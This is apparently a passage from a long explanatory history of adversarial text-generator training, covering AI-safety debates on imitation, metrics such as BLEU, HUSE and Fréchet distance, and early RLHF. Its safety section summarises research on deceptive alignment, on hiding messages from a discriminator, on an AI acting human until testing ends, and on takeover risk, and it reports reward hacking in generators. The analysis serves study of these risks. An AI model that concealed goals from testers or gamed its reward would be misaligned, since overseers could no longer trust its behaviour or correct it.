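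Another commenter argued more generally that someone who wants to alter a distribution in an important way needs to find only one change, while a judge has to consider every possible one. But they doubted that this is a problem for pure imitation. A hidden message doesn't help the generator fool the judge, so training doesn't encourage it. Training doesn't discourage it either, which becomes dangerous if the generator is also rewarded for something else that a hidden message could help with.

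Steganography is a problem for adversarial training in particular, and Arbital lists avoiding it as the main advantage of prediction. A predictor must give high probability to the pictures people really make, whose last digits can take any pattern. If a model reserves those digits for its own messages, it gives too little probability to the other patterns and scores worse. Similarly, a model that can only copy old novels will predict new ones badly, though it will do very well on any novel it has memorized from its training data.

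### An imitator that plans

Earlier objections concern imitators that fall short in some way, but Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, worried that even a successful imitator could be dangerous. People plan, so a system that imitates their decisions well has probably learned to plan too, but it is unlikely to plan exactly as people do. For example, a person might look ahead for a limited time and want a limited amount of something, while the imitator learns to plan without those limits. Such a planner would have reason to acquire resources and power.

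This worry applies to imitation in general, and Krueger's main example is a system that learns directly from human decisions, without a discriminator. He offered possible replies, including that small errors in imitation may be harmless and that designers might be able to rule out models that plan. He was very uncertain how serious the problem is.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reply to Krueger and to five other arguments that imitation could lead to human extinction. They first argue that a system that took total control over humanity and let everyone die would be a terrible imitation of a human, because no human has ever gained such control and very few who did would let everyone die. Advanced imitators, they add, will probably be good ones. Their point about control, unlike the one about extinction, is weaker than it looks, because nobody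 has ever had the means to take total control, so we can't tell from history how many people would refuse it.

They reply to Krueger that an imitator has to fit all of its data. No human has ever planned by first taking over the world to make sure of success, so a model that plans that way fits the data badly. A model that plans like a human in most situations and without limit in a few special ones would be needlessly complicated. If a slightly different model fits better, they expect training to find it. This argument is persuasive where the two kinds of planner behave differently in the training data. But Krueger is mostly worried about planners that behave the same in training and differently in new situations, and the training data can't correct that error.

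Two of the other arguments come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of Taylor's co-authors. In 2008 he argued that good prediction requires choosing what to think about, and that the part of the system making those choices might seize resources to make its predictions more accurate. Cohen and Hutter answer that this part's choices have only ever affected the calculation it belongs to. The idea that those choices could also affect events on Earth is more complicated and explains the part's experience no better, so the part has little reason to adopt it. In 2023 Yudkowsky argued that anything able to simulate a person's planning must itself be able to plan. Cohen and Hutter agree, but say that simulating a plan doesn't carry it out. For example, a simulated plan to manufacture computers by sending emails produces no computers unless something sends the emails.

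Christiano suggested in 2016 that an imitator might infer that its data comes from intelligent beings elsewhere, who will insert a well-timed "mistake" to gain influence over our world. Cohen and Hutter reply that the same data has a simpler explanation without these beings. The writer Gwern Branwen imagined in 2022 that a model might infer that it was in a story about an AI takeover and continue the story. Cohen and Hutter reply that a human author doesn't know how to take over the world, so an imitation of one would only write a story.

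The sixth argument, from Evan Hubinger and colleagues in 2019, is about deceptive alignment. Part of a network might have its own goals and imitate humans during training only to keep training from changing those goals, then pursue them after release. Cohen and Hutter give two main replies. First, nothing in the training data would lead this part to believe that it will still exist after the next update, so it has no reason to plan for release. Second, its only contribution during training is to approve the work of the part that imitates humans. A constant "yes" would work equally well, so training should gradually remove the scheming part. They admit that the second reply isn't decisive, because it depends on how the network is built.

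Their defense covers systems that learn directly from human examples. They consider systems that use reinforcement learning to plan over the long term a serious extinction risk. A generator trained against a discriminator resembles both. It is rewarded for seeming human, but training reinforces whatever earns that reward, including text that exploits the discriminator's mistakes. One of their replies to Hubinger and colleagues is that the original examples involve policy gradients rather than imitation. Most text generators trained against discriminators also use policy gradients, so that reply doesn't apply to them.

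### Hiding from the test

A later forum post, *Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI*, tries to turn the case for imitation into a proof. It assumes that for every human there is a machine that can pass a very strong Turing test, in which no combination of people and computers can tell it from that human, even over something like a year of life and using up to 10³⁰ computing operations. The proof replaces the people who run the world with their machine copies, one at a time, starting from the top. If a replacement changed the outcome, the rest of the world would have told the copy from the original, and the copy would have failed the test. The post concludes that a world run entirely by copies would turn out as well as one run by people, and counts this as alignment. It then repeats the argument with the best possible team of up to 10 billion humans, which would make the copies vastly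 superhuman as a group.

The proof works only if the copies are extremely good. If each replacement can shift the probability of a disaster by an amount too small to detect, billions of replacements could shift it a great deal. A commenter raised a similar concern, comparing the replacements to grains of sand added to a pile that seems stable until it collapses. The post's writer replied that piles made from the same mixed sand all behave alike, but that is true only if the copies are practically exact.

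Most of the dispute was about deception. The commenter jimrandomh argued that an AI smarter than a human would realize it was being tested, act human until the test was over, and then do what it wanted. The writer replied that such an AI would have failed, since passing means behaving like the human under all circumstances. In jimrandomh's view, this missed the purpose of a test, which is to find something out before it matters. If a teller passes a bank's honesty test, is hired, and then steals everything, it makes no sense to say the teller failed the test. If many applicants are con artists who are good at acting, the test is almost useless, and the bank would do better not to attract them.

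The writer maintained that passing is a mathematical property that does not depend on whether anyone checks for it. That makes the proof coherent, but the proof cannot be used to find out whether a particular machine has the property. Training against a discriminator can only reward behavior that the discriminator sees. The writer's best answer was that the simplest model that imitates a human would not include a hidden plan to stop imitating. This argument resembles Cohen and Hutter's reply to Hubinger and colleagues.

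This objection applies to any imitator that people verify by testing, whether or not it learned from a discriminator. jimrandomh argued that a test can't distinguish a system that has become weaker from one that is hiding its strength. The objection is therefore strongest when developers start with a system more capable than a human and train it to act like one, since a system that never had superhuman abilities has much less to hide.

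### More ability, and other rewards

Researchers disagree about whether imitators can have superhuman abilities. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that there is no reason to expect pure imitation to produce abilities beyond those of the people imitated. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) replies that language models imitate nearly everyone who has written anything, and so can combine more knowledge than any one person has. They also work faster, can search through far more possibilities, and can write their own software tools. Christiano had noted that the people giving the demonstrations can also use AI themselves, and a system that imitates them learns to do what they can do with AI's help. If imitators become superhuman, the case for their safety has to rest on their having human motives, because they will be able to do things that no human has had the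 chance to try.

Developers who want a model to do more than a human can usually add a reward for results and use a KL penalty to keep the model close to an imitator, a model trained to act as a person would. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) argues that this isn't a reliable safeguard. When an imitator is uncertain what a person would do, it gives some probability to many actions, including ones the person would never take. The penalty for choosing such an action is then modest, and a large enough reward can outweigh it. The proof concerns an idealized learner that no computer can run in full, though Cohen and colleagues think real systems could fail in the same way as they become more capable.

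Cohen, Hutter and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) had already described in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. It deliberately underestimates the probability of each action and uses the remaining probability to ask a human for help. For example, if there are only two possible actions and its cautious estimates for them are 50% and 30%, it asks the human what to do 20% of the time. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that if an event would have been unlikely with the human in charge, there is a limit on how likely it can become with the imitator in charge. They also proved that the requests for help quickly become rarer. The method uses no discriminator. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues say that nobody yet knows a practical way to approximate it, and that no leading language model uses anything like it.

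## 2018–2021: adversarial training compared with ordinary language modelling

From 2018, researchers compared adversarial training with ordinary language modelling on both quality, or how good each text is on its own, and diversity, or how much of the variety in human writing the generator reproduces. Ordinary language models usually did better. In earlier experiments, adversarial generators had beaten maximum likelihood training on BLEU, on an artificial language and in a test with poetry experts, but most of these tests measured only quality. Those early results had seemed to support a premise of the safety arguments, that a generator trained against a discriminator ends up writing much as people do.

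### Turning down the temperature

A generator that writes one good sentence over and over gets a perfect BLEU score. Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018), in *Language GANs Falling Short*, showed that an ordinary language model can win on such measures without any discriminator, if its user lowers the sampling temperature t. The model then draws each word with a probability proportional to

P(word | earlier words)^(1/t)

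At a temperature of 1, the model uses the probabilities it learned. If those are 60% for "cat" and 40% for "dog", a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 69% and 31%, and a temperature near zero produces "cat" every time. Lower temperatures therefore give safer and less varied text. At zero, the news model in these experiments always wrote the same sentence about a company's share price.

On the artificial language from the SeqGAN experiments, where lower scores are better, SeqGAN scored 8.74 and the best later adversarial model scored 6.91. Caccia and colleagues report that a maximum likelihood model scored 9.40 at its normal temperature, 5.50 at a temperature of 0.4 and 4.58 near zero. The model with the best score therefore repeats a single sequence. SeqGAN's success with poetry experts is open to the same doubt, because they saw one poem at a time and might have liked poems from a likelihood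 model at a lower temperature just as much.

To compare models fairly, Caccia and colleagues proposed a temperature sweep. They sample from each model at many temperatures and plot quality against diversity, which gives each model a curve instead of a single point. If one model's curve lies entirely on the better side of another's, that model is the better choice however much diversity the user wants.

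The sweep is needed because single scores often can't settle the comparison. The table gives results on news sentences, mostly from a benchmark run by the developers of SeqGAN. BLEU here counts runs of up to five words shared with reference sentences. Self-BLEU counts those shared among a model's own sentences, so a high score means repetitive output. LeakGAN, a 2017 system, passes the discriminator's internal features to the generator.

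| Source of the sentences | BLEU (quality) | Self-BLEU (repetition) |
|---|---|---|
| Human news text | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| SeqGAN | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| MaliGAN | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Adversarial feature matching | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| LeakGAN | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

The likelihood model beats LeakGAN on both measures. It has a much higher BLEU score than SeqGAN but repeats itself more, so only the sweep shows that it has the better curve. Feature matching did worst on repetition, although matching many features was supposed to discourage mode collapse.

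Neither the adversarial models trained by policy gradient nor the best one that avoided policy gradients beat the likelihood curve at any point, on the artificial language or on news. A cooperative method called CoT matched maximum likelihood on the artificial language but did worse on news. Caccia and colleagues had given the adversarial approach a good chance. They built their own adversarial model from improvements proposed in earlier papers, partly because most of the published code was prone to extreme mode collapse. They then searched 300 combinations of settings for it, but only a sixth as many for the likelihood model.

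Caccia and colleagues also tracked entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability, and found that it dropped sharply as soon as adversarial training began. Much of the apparent improvement in writing may therefore have come from an effect like lowering the temperature, which a user can do without adversarial training. They left open whether adversarial training does more than reproduce this effect. They concluded that, in these tasks, exposure bias was a smaller problem than the difficulty of the adversarial training meant to fix it.

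### Measures that miss repetition and nonsense

BLEU was also a poor measure of quality. When Caccia and colleagues tuned a model's temperature until its BLEU score matched that of real news, it produced phrases like "the decades and Senate of our assets". In *Training Language GANs from Scratch* (2019), de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues tested a model that chooses each word based only on the previous four. Its sentences were very poor, but its BLEU score was 20.67, compared with 20.73 for real text.

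Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly (2018), in *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation*, checked the measures themselves by damaging human text in known ways. They deleted words, swapped words around, and imitated mode collapse by keeping only sentences on a few topics. BLEU hardly reacted to deleted words, and neither BLEU nor self-BLEU noticed the missing topics. Self-BLEU can miss them because sentences on one topic don't have to share the same phrases. Two other measures did notice:

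- **The reverse language model score.** A new language model learns from the generated text, and the experimenters measure how well it predicts human text. If the generator never writes about some topic, the new model predicts human sentences on that topic badly. This score reacted to all three kinds of damage, but it requires training a new model every time.
- **The Fréchet distance.** An existing network turns each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The measure then compares the averages μ and the covariances Σ of the human (h) and generated (g) sentences:

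‖μ_h − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_h + Σ_g − 2(Σ_h Σ_g)^½)

The first part of the Fréchet distance grows when the two sets differ in their typical content, and the second grows when they differ in how that content varies. The distance was less sensitive than BLEU to swapped words. Neither measure would detect a model that had memorized its training sentences.

Semeniuta and colleagues then compared eight adversarial generators with an ordinary language model on short descriptive sentences. They tried up to 100 combinations of settings for a model and retrained the best version seven times, because the results of adversarial training can depend heavily on its random starting point. One adversarial model had nearly the same BLEU score as the language model (0.197 against 0.204), but it wrote lines like "sit young woman woman woman". Its Fréchet distance was 1.464, more than five times the language model's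 0.273.

The language model's strongest competitor was a version of SeqGAN with one reward for the whole sentence. Human raters gave its sentences 3.49 out of 5, compared with 3.37 for the language model's and 4.27 for real sentences. The difference between the two models is within the variation between training runs. On the reverse language model score, where lower is better, the adversarial model got 94.6 and the language model 80.3, so the adversarial model had lost variety for at most a small gain in quality. When Semeniuta and colleagues chose settings by Fréchet distance, the search favored the lowest learning rate for the adversarial stage, which changed the generator least.

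### Estimating what a perfect discriminator could do

All these comparisons need at least two measures, and it isn't obvious how much quality should count against diversity. Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, combined them by asking how often the best possible discriminator would be wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the discriminator sees a human text or a generated one. Their ideal score is

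L* = 2 × the lowest error rate that any discriminator can reach

It is 1 if the human and generated distributions are identical and 0 if they have no text in common. The best discriminator answers "human" whenever people write the text more often than the generator does, that is, when p(y) is greater than q(y). For each text, its chance of error is therefore half the smaller of the two probabilities. Adding these up and doubling the total gives

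L* = sum over all texts of min(p(y), q(y))

This is the overlap between the two distributions. In the earlier example of brief and long replies, people reply briefly 60% of the time and the wordy model 20%, so the overlap is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. The model that always replies briefly also scores 0.6 + 0 = 0.6, so by this measure the two models are equally far from human.

The formula also explains why people miss mode collapse. A person reading one text at a time can roughly estimate p, how people write, but not q, how often this generator produces such a text. Hashimoto and colleagues imagine that people choose evenly from a set of sentences while a generator always returns the same one. A sensible judge accepts every sentence in the set as human and so is wrong half the time, the same error rate as with a perfect generator. Judges could notice the collapse by reading many samples together, but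 that is expensive.

Since the best discriminator needs only p and q, Hashimoto and colleagues get the first from people and the second from the generator. Their method, Human Unified with Statistical Evaluation (HUSE), works like this:

1. Collect 100 human and 100 generated sentences.
2. Have 20 crowd workers rate how typical each sentence is, from 1 to 5, and take the average as a stand-in for p. On Reddit comments, these ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithm of how often a sentence really occurs.
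3. Calculate the log probability that the generator gives each sentence, divided by the sentence's length.
4. Treat the two numbers as coordinates, and guess the source of each sentence from its 16 nearest neighbors.
5. Double the error rate.

Using the human ratings alone in steps 4 and 5 gives a quality score. The diversity score is 1 + HUSE − quality, so it falls when the generator's probabilities help to identify the source. Three of the tasks gave these results:

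| Task | Temperature | HUSE | Quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines for news stories | 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Headlines for news stories | 0.7 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| Replies in casual conversation | 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Replies in casual conversation | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Single news sentences | 1.0 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

(A diversity score can slightly exceed 1 because the samples are small.)

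For headlines generated at the lower temperature, a discriminator that uses only human ratings is wrong 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the imitation were perfect. A discriminator that also uses the generator's probabilities is wrong only 13% of the time. One story was about the Buffalo Bills firing their president and general manager, and the human headline was "NFL's Bills shake up front office". The raters found the model's headline just as typical, but the model gave the human headline an extremely low probability because "front office" is an unusual way to describe those two jobs.

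A lower temperature therefore makes text look more human to people while making the generator as a whole easier to identify. The same applies to the temperature results of Caccia and colleagues. A likelihood model that outscores adversarial models at low temperature is not a better imitation of people, but its higher score shows that the adversarial models' scores didn't require better imitation either.

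A low HUSE score proves in principle that a model is far from human, but imperfect ratings can hide differences that a perfect discriminator would find, so a high score doesn't prove that the model is close. HUSE also requires access to the generator's probabilities. Hashimoto and colleagues tested no adversarial generators, but the finding about human judges applies to any study that relied on such judges to show that adversarial training works.

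### Attempts to repair the training

One cause of the poor results was that the discriminator's scores carried too little information. In *Diversity-Promoting GAN*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2018) trained an ordinary discriminator on restaurant reviews, and it reached 98% accuracy. It gave nearly all generated reviews a score of about zero, whether they read "Love it!" or described a meal. Near the top of the scale, a fairly unusual sentence and a very unusual one might score 0.997 and 0.998.

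Their system, DP-GAN, uses a language model as the discriminator. It is trained in an odd direction, to give high probability to the generator's text and low probability to human text. The reward for each word is

−log D(word | earlier words)

where D is the discriminator's probability. A word with a probability of 50% earns 0.7, and one with a probability of 1% earns 4.6. Since the reward has no ceiling, very unusual text still earns more than fairly unusual text. Stock phrases earn little because the discriminator has learned to predict them. Each word gets a reward of its own without any rollouts, and DP-GAN multiplies this by the average for the whole sentence.

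Given the opening "Excellent service, clean, nice ambience", both SeqGAN and the likelihood model continued with "Food is very good", while DP-GAN described a chicken and beef dish and recommended the restaurant. Across the test set, DP-GAN produced 49,600 distinct three-word sequences, compared with 6,600 for maximum likelihood. This was partly because it wrote more than twice as much, but it still produced nearly three times as many per word. Annotators ranked it best overall, though they found SeqGAN slightly more fluent. Xu and colleagues didn't run a temperature sweep, and a higher temperature might have given the likelihood model some of the same variety. Rewarding improbable words also risks rewarding nonsense, which is improbable too. The discriminator learns to penalise a particular kind of nonsense only after the generator has produced it.

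Another problem was instability. A generator learning from its own samples may hardly ever write anything that scores well, as Li and colleagues had found. Ke, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *ARAML*, took the samples from somewhere safer. They start with a human sentence, choose how many words to change, pick the positions at random, and use a language model to fill in plausible replacements. "A boy reading a book on a sofa" might become "a boy reading a newspaper on a sofa". The generator then learns from these altered sentences by maximum likelihood, with each one weighted in proportion to

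e^D(y)

Training pushes the discriminator's output, D, toward 1 for human text and 0 for generated text, so a convincing sentence counts about 2.7 times as much as an unconvincing one. MaliGAN also used weighted likelihood, but its samples came from the generator and were often poor.

ARAML was much more stable than its rivals, with results that varied little between runs. On image captions, its reverse perplexity, a version of the reverse language model score, was 35.8, compared with 38.8 for maximum likelihood and 49.2 for SeqGAN (lower is better). This was a real gain in coverage, but its captions were less fluent than those from maximum likelihood, with a perplexity of 27.0 against 18.8. On news, the gain in coverage was too small to distinguish from chance. Human judges of Chinese social media replies preferred ARAML to maximum likelihood for grammar, by 56.5% to 36.5%, and for relevance,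 by 50.5% to 37.5%. To get this stability, ARAML gives up having the generator practice on its own text, which was the main argument for adversarial training.

De Masson d'Autume and colleagues went the other way and removed maximum likelihood training altogether. If the best adversarial models are the ones that stay close to their likelihood starting point, that starting point may be holding them back. Their ScratchGAN begins with random parameters and relies on three ingredients:

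- **Dense rewards.** The discriminator reads the text word by word and gives a reward of 2D − 1 at every step, where D is its estimate that the text so far is human. Each word is then credited with its own reward and those that follow, with later rewards counting less. Early in training, a hopeless sentence can still earn something for a good opening.
- **Large batches.** Averaging over many samples reduces the random error in each policy gradient update. This made the largest difference.
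- **Regularization.** Standard techniques keep the discriminator from memorizing the training text, so that its rewards change more smoothly.

ScratchGAN trained successfully from all 50 random starting points tested, with no mode collapse. On news, its Fréchet distance was 0.015, compared with 0.084 for a model like SeqGAN without pretraining. Across a range of temperatures, it did slightly better than maximum likelihood on this measure. It is only a partial exception to the pattern, because maximum likelihood still did better on the language model scores, and ScratchGAN's perplexity on human news was 154, compared with 42 for the likelihood model. Perplexity favors a model trained to minimize it, but a gap this wide suggests that ScratchGAN gives very little probability to much of what people write.

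*Training Language GANs from Scratch* also lists what didn't help. Training against past versions of the generator and discriminator made no difference. A curriculum that began with a simple discriminator failed, and so did giving the discriminator five updates for each update of the generator. On small datasets, the discriminator quickly memorized the text. *Neural Language Generation* (2020), a survey of the field, still concluded that adversarial learning makes text generators worse, despite all these attempts to improve it.

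### Discriminators that already know the language

Earlier discriminators had been trained only on one modest dataset. Wu, Li and Yu (2020), in *TextGAIL*, suspected that this made their rewards unreliable, so they used pretrained models for both the generator and the discriminator. The generator was GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, and the discriminator was RoBERTa, a 125-million-parameter model built for reading text rather than writing it. Both are much smaller than the models that researchers trained against discriminators in 2025 and 2026.

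The second half of the name TextGAIL comes from Ho and Ermon's *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), which brought the discriminator to tasks such as controlling a simulated robot. A learner there sees demonstrations by an expert but no reward. One could train it to copy the expert's action in each situation, but small errors lead it into situations the expert never faced, much as exposure bias does in text. Ho and Ermon instead have the learner match the expert's occupancy measure, which *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) defines as

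ρ(s, a) = π(a | s) × sum over times t of γ^t × P(the state at time t is s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later steps count less. To match this measure, the learner has to reach each state as often as the expert does and act the same way there.

With only a few demonstrations, most pairs of states and actions never appear. Exact matching would therefore forbid the learner from ever doing them, just as a text generator would have to repeat its training sentences. Ho and Ermon use a softer comparison, in which a discriminator learns to tell the expert's pairs from the learner's and supplies the reward. With an ideal discriminator, as *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) explains, the learner minimizes

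Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures − λ × entropy of the learner

Goodfellow and colleagues derived the same divergence for images. The entropy term, weighted by λ, rewards the learner for varying its actions.

Wu and colleagues treat the prompt as the state and the whole text as a single action. That makes their set-up very close to earlier adversarial text generators, and the important changes are in the details. The discriminator is contrastive, which means that it reads a human text and a generated text for the same prompt and compares them. It gives them scores h and g, and the generator's reward is

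e^g / (e^h + e^g)

If the human text scores 2 and the generated text scores 1, the reward is 0.27. If the scores are equal, it is 0.5. The reward is the discriminator's estimate of the chance that the generated text is the human one, as in a forced choice between the two. An ordinary discriminator scores the generated text without comparing it with a human answer to the same prompt.

The generator learns through proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy gradient method from which GRPO takes its limit on each update. PPO calculates the ratio r of the text's new probability to its old one, and maximizes the smaller of

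r × A and (r held between 1 − ε and 1 + ε) × A

where A is the reward after normalization. With ε at 0.2, for example, a good text brings no further gain once it has become 20% more probable. This keeps one misleading score from dragging the generator far off course. At the start, human texts with a fixed high reward also make up 30% of what the generator learns from, and this share then shrinks.

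Both safeguards were essential. In a task where the model writes a sentence around three given words, removing PPO raised perplexity from 15 to 111, and removing the human texts raised it to 133. Putting pretrained models into SeqGAN without these safeguards failed in the same way. Replacing the contrastive discriminator with an ordinary one did less damage, lowering BLEU from 16.2 to 13.7.

TextGAIL faced a stronger opponent than earlier systems had, a GPT-2 fine-tuned by maximum likelihood, and Wu and colleagues ran a temperature sweep. Its curve was clearly better on image captions and about the same on news. It was more consistently better on the two tasks with a prompt, writing from three words and ending a short story. Crowd workers compared the two models on 100 samples from each task, with five workers per sample:

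| Task | Preferred TextGAIL | Preferred maximum likelihood | Couldn't decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions | 31.2% | 27.6% | 41.2% |
| News sentences | 44.2% | 44.2% | 11.6% |
| Sentence from three words | 59.6% | 34.6% | 5.8% |
| Story endings | 60.5% | 23.4% | 16.1% |

Only the results for the two prompted tasks are statistically significant. In one story, Ben passes his driving test and then learns that his father has died. One of the likelihood model's endings was "Ben was happy that his dad was alive", while in one of TextGAIL's he mourned his father.

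The discriminator seems to have learned something about whether text makes sense, as well as about its style. Wu and colleagues tested it separately on choosing the sensible ending to a story, and it was right 79.1% of the time without any training on that test. A GPT-2 trained on similar stories was right 69.6% of the time. A discriminator without pretraining scored 51.2%, no better than guessing, so nearly all of this knowledge came from pretraining.

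A newly trained classifier identified 94% of texts correctly when the likelihood model wrote the generated half, and 77% when TextGAIL did, which is still far above the 50% expected from guessing. The classifier was also another RoBERTa, so it may miss some of the same flaws as the discriminator. TextGAIL is the best evidence from the period that adversarial training can improve on a well-tuned language model, at least for short texts with a prompt. The evidence doesn't extend to open-ended writing, where TextGAIL's advantage was small or absent.

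### Nonsense that passes as human

A pretrained discriminator can still mistake gibberish for human writing. In *An Adversarially-Learned Turing Test for Dialog Generation Models*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) started with a discriminator trained to tell human replies on Reddit from those of DialoGPT, a version of GPT-2 made for conversation. They then trained a generator by policy gradient to raise the discriminator's score. Asked "Why does anything exist?", an early version of the generator produced mock-biblical gibberish that included "thou shalt thank him over zeth thou thirstin", and replies of this kind fooled the discriminator. Its training data had contained no such text, so it had not learned to associate it with machines.

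Here the aim was a better discriminator rather than a better generator. Gao and colleagues alternate between two phases:

1. **Attack.** Train the generator to fool the discriminator until the discriminator's accuracy falls below a threshold, or until a limit on training steps.
2. **Defense.** Train the discriminator on the generator's replies until its accuracy recovers.

They changed the usual method in two ways. The generator returns to its pretrained state before every attack, because it is hard to restore fluent English once it has learned to write gibberish. The discriminator trains on the replies from every past attack, so that it can still detect old attacks as it learns to detect new ones. Christiano had recommended much the same thing for his discriminator, Eva. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues saw no benefit from past versions, but they were judging the generator's text, whereas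 the aim here is for the discriminator to retain what it has learned.

The attacks also showed mode collapse. The generator found one kind of reply that fooled the classifier after almost any message, so the classifier learned little from it. Gao and colleagues therefore added a second classifier, which distinguishes the real reply to a message from a random one, and combined the two scores by taking the square root of their product. A reply that scores 0.9 for sounding human but 0.1 for relevance gets only 0.3. They also varied the sampling temperature to produce a wider range of attacks.

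After about 30 rounds, the discriminator's accuracy stayed above 75% even after a new attack, compared with 50% for guessing. The table compares the original classifier with one trained in the conventional adversarial way and with the final discriminator.

| Source of the machine replies | Original classifier | Conventional adversarial training | Final discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating a line from the conversation | 97.7% | 81.6% | 96.7% |
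| DialoGPT, most probable words | 80.7% | 54.4% | 87.7% |
| DialoGPT, random sampling | 45.8% | 48.2% | 69.5% |
| Adversarial generators, worst case | 51.8% | 41.0% | 85.3% |
| GPT-3, most probable words | 69.9% | 78.0% | 85.7% |
| GPT-3, random sampling | 46.0% | 58.9% | 62.6% |

The original classifier did worse than chance on sampled replies from DialoGPT, the model it had been trained to detect. The conventionally trained discriminator still scored below 50% against the worst attack because it had lost its ability to detect earlier ones. The improvement on GPT-3 matters most because the final discriminator had never trained on GPT-3's replies, so training against gibberish and other attacks had helped it detect machine text more generally.

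The discriminator was still wrong on more than a third of the sampled GPT-3 replies, and a generator can exploit even one consistent mistake. Gao and colleagues didn't test whether a generator rewarded by the final discriminator would write replies that people prefer. The attacks looked more like conversation by the fortieth round, but the published example is still ungrammatical, beginning "Man, as an Buddhist, that answer is, in fact, no."

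## 2019–2024: reward models that judge which answer is better

In 2019, researchers at OpenAI began training language models to write text that people prefer. They asked people which of several texts was best, trained a network called a preference reward model to predict the choices, and used its predictions as the reward. As Gehrmann (2025) recounts in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, earlier systems had rewarded text for sharing words with a human reference or for fooling a discriminator. Both earlier rewards treat human text as the best possible answer.

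Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, explain why imitating human writing can be a poor target. Maximum likelihood training doesn't distinguish serious errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as an odd choice of synonym. It also pushes a model to reproduce bad human writing along with good. Training against a discriminator has the second fault too, as Christiano's block-stacking robot showed. Training on preferences avoids it, because anyone choosing between a slowly built stack and a collapsed one would choose the slowly built one.

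### Turning choices into a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which researchers had already used for video games and simulated robots, has three stages:

1. People see several answers to the same prompt and choose the best or rank them.
2. A reward model learns to give each answer a score, r, that predicts these choices.
3. The generator learns to raise its score, usually through PPO, with a KL penalty.

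The second stage uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the results of paired comparisons:

P(people prefer A to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. Training minimizes the average of

−log P(people prefer the chosen answer to the rejected one)

which is 0.31 if people did choose A and 1.31 if they chose B. TextGAIL's discriminator compared human and generated text with the same formula, and in 2025 researchers applied this loss to the text of teacher and student models.

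Only the difference between two of a reward model's scores matters, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set it so that human-written summaries averaged 0, and a generated summary can score higher. Unlike a perfect discriminator, a perfect reward model would stay correct when the generator changes, because people's preference between two texts doesn't depend on how often the generator writes them. Real reward models, like real discriminators, can still be badly wrong about unfamiliar text.

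This is why RLHF usually includes a KL penalty. The full reward for an answer y to a prompt x is then

r(x, y) − β log( P_new(y | x) / P_ref(y | x) )

where P_ref is the model before this stage of training. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) show what can happen without the penalty. They rewarded GPT-2 for continuing stories in a way that a sentiment classifier scored as positive, and it wrote "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

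### What the labelers rewarded

Ziegler and colleagues had paid labelers choose the best of four texts. 5,000 of these choices were enough to change a model's style. Labelers preferred the trained model's continuations over those of the original model 88% of the time when the goal was positive text and 86% of the time when it was descriptive text.

Training the model to summarize took 60,000 choices by labelers. They preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles, but the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences. Copying the first three sentences of the text, which required no training, beat the human summaries 97% of the time for Reddit and 89% for news. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers were checking for copying because it was a quick way to confirm accuracy. Copying did make the summaries more accurate,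 with 26 of 30 accurate for Reddit and 29 of 30 for news, compared with 6 of 30 for the original model on each. The reward model had learned the labelers' preferences, which didn't quite match what the researchers wanted.

They also retrained the reward model 19 times on the generator's latest output, much as others retrain a discriminator. For summaries, labelers preferred the resulting text about two thirds of the time over text produced using a reward model trained only once. Retraining made no clear difference for style. It also made the labelers' work hard to check, which helps explain why nobody caught the preference for copying in time.

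Stiennon and colleagues collected comparisons in large batches and trained their labelers carefully. The labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other. Other labelers then compared the models' summaries of Reddit posts with the post writers' own summaries. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on preferences won 61% of these comparisons, while a model ten times as large, trained only on human summaries, won 43%. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on preferences won about 65%, after an adjustment for its longer summaries. This is good evidence that a model can surpass its human examples, although these examples were casual summaries, not professional writing.

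Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method to general requests from OpenAI's customers. Labelers first wrote example answers for supervised fine-tuning, then ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, giving up to 36 pairs per prompt. The resulting models, called InstructGPT, started from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time. InstructGPT also invented facts about half as often as GPT-3 in tasks such as summarizing a given text. Training lowered its scores on some standard language tests, but mixing in ordinary next-word prediction reversed most of the decline.

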